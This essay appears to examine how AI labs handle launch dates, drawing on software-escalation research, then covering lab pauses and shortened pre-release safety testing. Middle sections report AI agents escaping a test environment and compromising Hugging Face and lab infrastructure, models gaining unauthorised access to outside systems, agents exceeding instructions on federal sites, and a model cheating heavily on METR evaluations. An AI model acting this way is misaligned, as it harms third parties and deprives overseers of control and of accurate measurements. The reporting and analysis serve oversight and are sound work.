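Software has produced far more late projects than spaceflight, but researchers know less about each one. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) sent questionnaires to 2,231 auditors who monitor software projects, and 579 replied. The more experienced respondents estimated that 30% to 40% of projects escalate. On average, escalating projects continued for 21 months after the point when, in the auditors' judgment, managers should have stopped or redirected them.

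Most of the auditors described one escalating project, while the others described one that had gone smoothly. Only 23% of the escalating projects ended up complete and successful, compared with 84% of the smooth ones. Much of that gap comes from the question, which asked for comparison projects that the auditor had never thought of stopping.

The best predictor of escalation was a manager who argued that the project had come too far, or was too close to the end, to stop. The odds of escalation were about 21 times as high when managers argued this. They were seven times as high when managers hid bad news from their superiors or distorted it, and four times as high when managers pointed to money already spent. This fits Conlon and Garland's view that nearness to completion matters more than sunk cost. But the auditors were guessing at other people's motives, and they already knew how each project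 had turned out.

A project may also seem nearly finished when it is not. Keil and colleagues cite software projects that programmers reported as 90% complete for half of the projects' duration.

Some public commitments seem to reduce escalation. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) cites earlier research in which people became less willing to escalate after publicly setting a limit on resources. Unlike a launch date, which commits a company to finishing, a spending limit commits it to stopping at some point.

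Managers can keep a late project going only if the people doing the work tell them it is late. Developers sometimes hide delays by taking shortcuts, deliberately leaving flaws in the software to save time. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (INFORMS, 2001) describes a team that was behind on the software for a new factory. The team met its deadline by taking a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, at a time when its own part in the failure would be less obvious. A few months later the software failed and shut the plant, which cost more than installing it late would have.

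Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when developers take shortcuts to meet deadlines. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains and tests the model. Two developers work for a manager who can see whether they are on time but not whether they take shortcuts. Each has a probability p of getting an impossible deadline, and must then either report a delay or take a shortcut. A developer who is late while the other is on time looks bad and incurs a career penalty, C. If one of them takes a shortcut, both incur a smaller penalty, Q₁, because poor software harms the company's reputation. If both do, each incurs Q₂, which lies between Q₁ and C.

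Suppose that your colleague always reports delays honestly. If you do the same, you look bad only when your colleague happened to get a manageable deadline, so your expected penalty is (1 − p)C. A shortcut costs you Q₁ for certain. Honesty is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)C < Q₁, or equivalently p > 1 − Q₁/C.

With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, the critical value of p, the share of deadlines that are impossible, is 0.5. If 40% are impossible, the loss from honesty is 2.4 and the loss from a shortcut is 2, so you take the shortcut. If 90% are impossible, the loss from honesty falls to 0.4, so you choose honesty.

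Austin reached the surprising conclusion that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines, because there is little shame in being late when nearly everyone is. Adding slack to the schedule makes lateness rarer, and so more embarrassing for anyone who is still late.

However, Austin's prediction assumes that developers settle on honesty because it leaves both of them better off, and the model doesn't guarantee this. If your colleague always takes shortcuts, they are never late, and you look bad every time you are honest. You then do better by taking shortcuts too, whatever the value of p. So in the model, above the critical value, both developers may be honest or both may take shortcuts.

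Basten and colleagues tested the prediction on German students, using the penalties above. In the first experiment, 48 students simply chose between the two options. In the second, 124 students did small web programming tasks.

| Experiment | Share of deadlines that were impossible | Shortcuts, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
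| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

As Austin predicted, students facing an impossible deadline were more honest when such deadlines were common, but shortcuts did not vanish even when more than half of deadlines were impossible. In the programming experiment, the effect was too small to offset the larger number of impossible deadlines. Students took shortcuts on 36% of all tasks when nearly every deadline was impossible, compared with 26% when fewer than half were, so a manager who followed Austin's advice there would have ended up with more bad software. The main statistical test also treated every decision as independent, although each student made many. When Basten and colleagues compared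 pairs of students instead, the trend in the programming experiment was not significant.

Austin's more practical advice is to separate estimates from deadlines. As INFORMS describes it, managers should add time to their best estimates when planning and subtract time when setting targets for developers, who understand that they will often miss those targets. A company can do this internally, but it is much harder with a public launch date, because customers treat the date as an estimate while staff treat it as a target. The inequality also suggests gentler remedies, such as punishing lateness less or making the consequences of a shortcut worse for the person who takes it.

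### Targets and cheating

Corner-cutting also requires someone to report unfinished work as complete. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether a specific target makes such false reports more common. The researchers gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle in which they made words out of seven letters. Some students were told only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words per round, which about a tenth of an earlier group had reached, and some of these also earned $2 each time they met it. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed that nobody could link their reports to their worksheets, but the researchers had a hidden way of matching them.

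| Instruction | Students who overstated their result at least once | False claims of nine words after making exactly eight |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal of nine words | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, with payment | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Most students were honest even when they could earn money by lying. Those who lied did so mainly when they had narrowly missed the target. The goal raised the rate of lying even when no money was attached, though the evidence for this is fairly weak because the result only just passed a one-sided test (p = 0.048). The rate did not differ significantly between paid and unpaid goals. The goals did not clearly improve performance, but the students had only one minute, which left them little room to try harder.

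Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, went on to argue that researchers had overstated the benefits of goals and that goals cause systematic harm. Later evidence is less clear. *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* repeated and extended an American experiment on goals and cheating, though its conditions differed from those of Schweitzer and colleagues. Its 101 participants did a search task after being told to do their best or given goals that were either constantly high or rising. The goals did not have the expected effect on cheating, but with so few people in each of the three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

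### What an AI launch shares with these cases

People seem most likely to cut corners when everyone can see the deadline, few can see the quality of the work, and nobody outside checks it. The factory's managers knew immediately that the software was on time, but it took them months to learn that it was bad. Schweitzer and colleagues promised their students anonymity, and thought goals might not increase cheating much if other people could see the results.

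An AI launch with an announced date has the first two features. Customers and investors notice a delay immediately, but they can judge the safety testing only from the lab's own system card. They will soon find out if the model is bad at coding. It may take months for anyone to discover a dangerous ability that testers missed, and it would be even harder to show that another two weeks of tests would have caught it.

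The *International AI Safety Report* noted that outside checks on labs are limited. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator that did not develop the drug, while a lab's testers usually work for the company that wants to launch. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, even the drug regulator did worse close to a deadline. A lab that releases models every few months may also repeat NASA's mistake of approving one launch before understanding the results of the previous one.

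Labs have more flexibility than NASA did. They don't have to launch in a particular week to meet a planetary alignment, and if a problem turns up later, they can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. This makes a short test less reckless than it would be for a shuttle, but it also gives managers an excuse to shorten one. That excuse doesn't hold if the lab has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

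A lab's temptation to cut testing also depends on how much it loses by being late. If Austin's reasoning carries over, a lab that has missed several deadlines without much damage should be less tempted than one about to miss its first.

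## What have AI labs done when an announced date slipped?

AI models are often late, and labs usually admit it in a short post. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 was months away and would include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI no longer planned to release separately. In April he wrote on X that OpenAI would release o3 after all and that GPT-5 would follow in a few months. He said OpenAI had found it harder than expected to combine everything in one model, thought it could make GPT-5 much better than planned, and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. GPT-5 came out on 7 August.

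That summer OpenAI twice delayed another model, an open-weight one that anyone would be able to download. In June 2025 Altman moved the release from June to later in the summer because researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July, shortly before the new date, he postponed it again without naming a date. OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests, since it could not take the weights back after publishing them. It released the model on 5 August, along with a study in which it had deliberately trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The study concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold. This shows that OpenAI ran tests of the kind it had promised, but not that those tests delayed the release.

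Other labs explained less. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 3 for the end of 2024, and it arrived in mid-February 2025. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, in April 2025. Outsiders learned why it was delayed only from people inside the company, who told The Wall Street Journal a month later that Meta had pushed back its internal release date because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

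None of these delays looks like escalation, because the labs gave up the announced date when they got bad news or thought they could do better. The engineering reasons they gave are fairly believable, since a company gains little by inventing problems with its own product.

### A capability goal met on time

In autumn 2025, Altman also set a goal of September 2026 for an "automated AI research intern" and March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

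By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in OpenAI's research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, though it also covers tasks several times as long.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published its own assessment. OpenAI probably did meet a reasonable version of the goal, given how heavily its researchers now rely on agents. But "research intern" was vague enough that a slightly different definition could have moved the completion date months earlier or later. A lab with such a loosely defined goal has less reason to escalate or cut corners, because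 it can usually find a fair interpretation under which it has succeeded.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

By 2026, labs were also holding models back because of their capabilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos, its most capable model at hacking, from the public. In June it released what Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

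*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) gave a less flattering account, in which Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, called for the whole industry to slow down, "released that model anyway" and filed to go public. Then, by mid-June, the White House shut down the company's flagship models.

The two accounts differ on whether anything important had changed by June. If Anthropic waited until it had safeguards that made Mythos much less useful to criminals, its reason for withholding the model no longer applied. If the safeguards were weak, competition or the coming share sale might explain the timing better. Penn's remark supports the first explanation, but Penn works for Anthropic, which was selling the model. The White House's intervention doesn't settle the question either, because a government's decision to pull a model or leave it alone doesn't establish whether the model is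 safe.

### OpenAI slows down after an attack by its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. For its latest models intended for release, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks.

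OpenAI confirmed the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and accept human oversight. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

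OpenAI had meanwhile slowed work on Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It promised more testing before any release, and slower development until it had the right safeguards. On 3 September, less than four weeks later, it began releasing Astra, in what *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) described as a phased release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical threshold, and that OpenAI planned to offer it to paying users and developers over the following week.

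In its headline for *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026), TechRadar wrote that OpenAI had released Astra "anyway because it took 'years of research and big bets'". The "because" was TechRadar's, so the headline does not show that OpenAI reasoned from sunk costs. Praising the years of work behind a product is different from giving them as the reason to sell it. OpenAI had said it would slow down until it had the right safeguards, so releasing Astra implied that it believed it now had them, though it may have been wrong. Outsiders cannot tell how many weeks Astra was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

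OpenAI's figures suggest that the restrictions on Astra redirected research more than they reduced it. In the week after 7 August, computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

By these numbers, the total fell by about 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. That gain was a rise of 17.2%, so the other models started with about 293. The total therefore went from 393 units to 384.

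The restrictions could still serve their purpose. OpenAI wanted to keep a dangerous model inside more secure systems, and it could do that while its researchers worked on something else. But anyone who hoped the restrictions would slow AI research as a whole has reason to be disappointed.

Some observers doubted the stated reason. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that people online were asking whether labs would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders could hardly tell a pause for safety from one caused by a bad run. The September figures partly address this doubt. They show that reinforcement learning fell sharply after 20 July, as it would in a real pause. They also show that researchers moved to other models, which a company inventing a story about its caution would probably have left out. But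 the figures don't show how well the suspended runs had been going.

A pause for safety can also help a lab keep its customers and staff. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argued that OpenAI would not last long if its products were unreliable. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to pause. Liu noted that investors were already disappointed with its revenue, which was growing far more slowly than Anthropic's. Whatever the balance of these pressures, OpenAI may have paused for safety, but a pause that also keeps staff and customers is weaker evidence that a lab will accept losses for safety.

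According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

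### What Anthropic paused that summer

On 14 August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 1 September, it disclosed that it had already paused some work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Most of that training had since resumed.

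The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Anthropic had paused certain kinds of training and testing rather than the development of a whole model. But someone who read only the first would have got the wrong impression.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) welcomed the pauses and new controls at both companies, though some thought the labs needed to do more.

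### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to announce further delays. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data.

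Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard than it had yet reached. If the company was still not satisfied in January, it would wait longer.

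Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous uses, and had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it kept testing. In July, OpenAI had similarly paused internal access to a model that could work for long periods, then restored it after strengthening the safeguards. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making later models more capable.

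The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. The separate pause in releases has no end date and depends on the classifiers improving. Some coverage confused the two. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model.

Sources disagree about how much the training delay slows AI down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate, modelled by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.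 The group thought its model slightly understated the effect.

Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, which helps explain the gap between six weeks and three days. A training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. If the estimate is right, the delay probably also sets Anthropic back less than six weeks relative to its competitors, for the same reason.

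The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimated that if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The group expected that to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians and are very uncertain.

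Amodei said the purpose of the training delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, and none of the estimates measures that benefit. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls, so six weeks spent protecting them might be worthwhile even if dangerous models arrived on almost the same day as they would have without the delay.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic was doing too little. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but argued that AI companies should pause research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.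 He added that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice, in ways outsiders cannot easily see. In Anthropic's defense, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, which included moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

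An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and that it had already delayed some pretraining.

Reports like this are valuable because they describe what staff believed before a decision. But the sources are anonymous, some of them are outside the two companies, and Mills did not say how many employees shared the fear. If Anthropic's managers paused releases after hearing these worries, they acted on bad news, which people who escalate fail to do. Releasing the same models over their staff's objections, with the problems unsolved, would look much more like escalation.

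### Do the delays look like escalation?

A lab's stated reason counts for more when outsiders can compare it with something.

| Delay | Date announced beforehand | Stated reason | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | "Months" away, as of February 2025 | Difficulty combining features; higher quality; capacity | The quality of the model, but not what the extra time added |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, second delay | July 2025 | More safety tests | The safety study published with the model |
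| Astra | None | Possible critical hacking ability | OpenAI's public rating of the model, and its figures on computing power |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None | Need for more evidence of alignment | Very little |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | None known | Security of the weights; alignment | Very little, unless outside evaluators working inside the company report on it |
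| Anthropic's general releases | None known | Misuse classifiers below standard | Whether new models stay off the market, and how well the filters work when they return |

According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access". They might be able to see whether the company really planned to start in November and what it did with the extra weeks. The public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

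As far as outsiders can see, none of these labs escalated its commitment to a date. They postponed work after bad news or when they expected trouble. Anthropic also moved engineers off new products, whereas a company escalating its commitment to a launch would have assigned more engineers to finish it.

The case for escalation is stronger if the project is the building of ever more capable models. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI restricted one family of models, and its researchers soon used most of the freed computing power on others. Moving chips to other work is not a sunk cost error, though it could look like a programme continuing despite every setback. A manager who ignored past spending entirely would also want to use the chips. The decision should be judged by whether the other work was safe enough to continue, which the figures do not show.

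Liu reported that during the August pause, Altman said OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Conlon and Garland's work on project completion would predict that a nearly finished product goes ahead while more distant ones wait. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since the run OpenAI paused may have been meant for a later model.

Amodei said Anthropic would stop altogether if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Earlier research suggested that people escalate less after publicly setting a limit on resources, but anyone can check a spending limit against the accounts. Amodei's condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and people who escalate tend to be slow to believe that their plan is failing. His condition therefore offers less protection than it seems to, however sincerely he meant it.

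These cases are also a skewed sample, because outsiders see only the dates that a lab announces or somebody leaks. Labs set many other dates internally and can abandon them without telling anyone. A lab also has more incentive to announce a delay when the reason is flattering. If it postpones one model for safety and another because training went badly, it may publicise only the first, which would make safety look like a more common cause of delay than it is. If labs start to keep their strongest models for internal use, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, there will be even fewer public dates to compare with actual releases.

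The other bias hides escalation, because a list of missed dates contains only cases in which the lab eventually gave up the date. A lab that responded to bad news by adding more people and money would often have launched on time, perhaps after shortening its safety tests, and so would not be on the list.

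## Has safety testing been shortened to meet a launch date?

The clearest case of a lab shortening its safety tests to meet a launch date is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. There are more reports about later models, but they are harder to interpret because a short test may have been planned that way from the start.

### GPT-4o's single week

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch on the May date set by the company's leaders. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, the model was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The company invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one of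 the article's three anonymous sources.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

The representative also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April, when it was clear that time would be tight, the team and company leaders agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Spending more to keep the date is consistent with escalation of commitment, but also with having found a sound way to finish on time.

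The fallback plan could work only if someone recognised an alarming result before the launch. But the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. This is probably the strongest evidence of corner-cutting in the episode, because it comes from the company's side and concerns the step of interpreting the results.

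Two former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead one of its safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Both remarks suggest that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. But Leike was writing about the company's culture in general and Saunders had left in February, so neither remark is a first-hand account of that week.

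### What the lawsuits add

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. According to PPC Land, they allege that Sam Altman moved the launch to 13 May, the day before Google launched a competing model, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to seven days. Tech Policy Press reports that Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. If this is right, OpenAI hurried mainly to beat a rival, and we don't need sunk costs or an earlier promise to explain the rush.

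The complaint's claim about "months" of testing is an allegation that goes further than the Post's reporting, and later filings do not corroborate it. Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, repeat it and support it with a quotation from the Post's anonymous source. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o also complicates the claim. Outside red teamers had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued testing until late June. The single week was for the Preparedness Framework evaluations.

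The Raines' lawyers also argue that OpenAI used the wrong kind of test. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* draws on OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5 to compare two tests of how GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 100% when tested with one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. Another month of single-prompt tests would not have revealed this serious weakness, and neither would a longer run of the Preparedness Framework tests, which were designed to detect catastrophic risks.

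### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said testing had gone from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless". Many other outlets repeated the story, but it comes from a single investigation that relied at least partly on unnamed testers. OpenAI denied that it had compromised on safety.

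System cards and evaluators' reports can partly show whether testing was shortened. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled the testing periods that labs and outside testers have disclosed. The outside testers include METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong.

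| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
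| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models more than tripled between September 2024 and August 2025, the period in which the Financial Times reported a drastic cut. The report could still be right about other testers. But very short outside tests were not new in April 2025, since METR had only six days with o1-preview the previous autumn. The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released that model but did not say how long each had access.

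Press coverage of o3 shows how easily a short testing period can be reported as a cut in testing time. METR wrote that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time", and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* contrasted this with the testing of earlier models. TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant it had less time than for o1, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

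At Anthropic, the trend for the UK institute was the opposite. Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second two days later. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anthropic released the model without that assessment and disclosed Apollo's decision in its system card.

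The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that comes close, as METR received it four weeks before release and worked on it for three weeks. A lab's own staff may have much longer to test a model than outsiders do. miclchen's list gives only "a number of weeks" for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and nothing for Meta or xAI, whose testing times are therefore unknown and could be shorter than those in the table.

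The time between test results and launch also matters. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before OpenAI released the model, but gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. A lab that gets results just before a launch is in a similar position to NASA's managers, who lacked the latest O-ring findings at Challenger's main readiness review.

### Are there good reasons to test faster?

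One defence of shorter testing is that automated tests can check more in less time. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) ran automated evaluations throughout training and again on the launched model. It also reused attacks that people had devised against earlier models instead of recruiting people to attack the new one. OpenAI said the old attacks still worked often enough to be informative. On one set, GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers only 51% of the time.

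Automated tests save time in checking whether a known attack still works, but they are a less convincing replacement for people who look for new attacks. A lab could check whether automation makes up for shorter testing by giving human testers several weeks with a model after the automated tests finish. If the testers repeatedly found nothing important, the shorter procedure would look justified. The drop in GPT-4o's score from 100% to 73.5% is evidence against relying on one narrow kind of test.

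Short tests also tend to underestimate a model's abilities, because testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring them out fully. METR tested o3 with only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. OpenAI similarly called its GPT-4.5 results a lower bound on the model's abilities. A lab that tests too briefly is therefore more likely to miss that a model has crossed a capability threshold than to wrongly conclude that it has.

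A second defence is that labs can spread testing over development by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. This can be better than leaving all testing to the last week, because the lab finds problems while they are still easy to fix. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and mostly earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, though OpenAI also gave its outside assessors the final launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini.

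A checkpoint is a different model from the one the public gets. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking problems. A lab spends two weeks testing a January checkpoint, which solves 42%. It then trains the model for another month, and the released version solves 53%. The January tests, however careful, could not show that the released model had passed the threshold. New tools added at launch can also push a model past the threshold without further training. However, an early version that has not yet learned to refuse may reveal dangerous abilities more readily than the finished product.

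A lab could run the same tests on a checkpoint and on the released model, then publish both sets of scores. If the scores barely differed over several releases, testing checkpoints would be a good substitute for testing the released model. OpenAI partly did this with its final automated check of GPT-4.5, but that check did not repeat METR's experiments on the released version.

The third defence is that small updates need less testing. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and that it performed worse than existing reasoning models on most of the framework's evaluations. METR spent seven days on what OpenAI called "quick experiments" and got results in line with OpenAI's own numbers, so the defence is fairly convincing for GPT-4.5. It does not work for o3, which METR found more capable than any other public model and more capable than past trends had predicted. A lab learns how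 large an update is partly by testing it. A lab could make this defence more credible by publishing its predictions before the tests and comparing them with the results.

More time and better access would not solve every problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI had answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version and its raw reasoning, but could not measure the model's abilities reliably because the model cheated so often. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a human. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

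METR also noted that OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*, but it depends on labs for early access, so it has some reason to word its complaints gently.

### Is this quiet corner-cutting?

The strongest evidence that a lab quietly rushed its safety process concerns GPT-4o. OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous tests and published a framework for them. It then left its advisers little time to consider the results, and the public learned of this from a newspaper two months after the launch. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dropped any of the tests. The preparedness representative denied skimping on them, and no published document lists what the team had originally planned.

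Held also told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke that promise within a year. But OpenAI could reply that it kept the promise by running automated tests throughout GPT-4.5's training. Held gave no number of days, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the promise.

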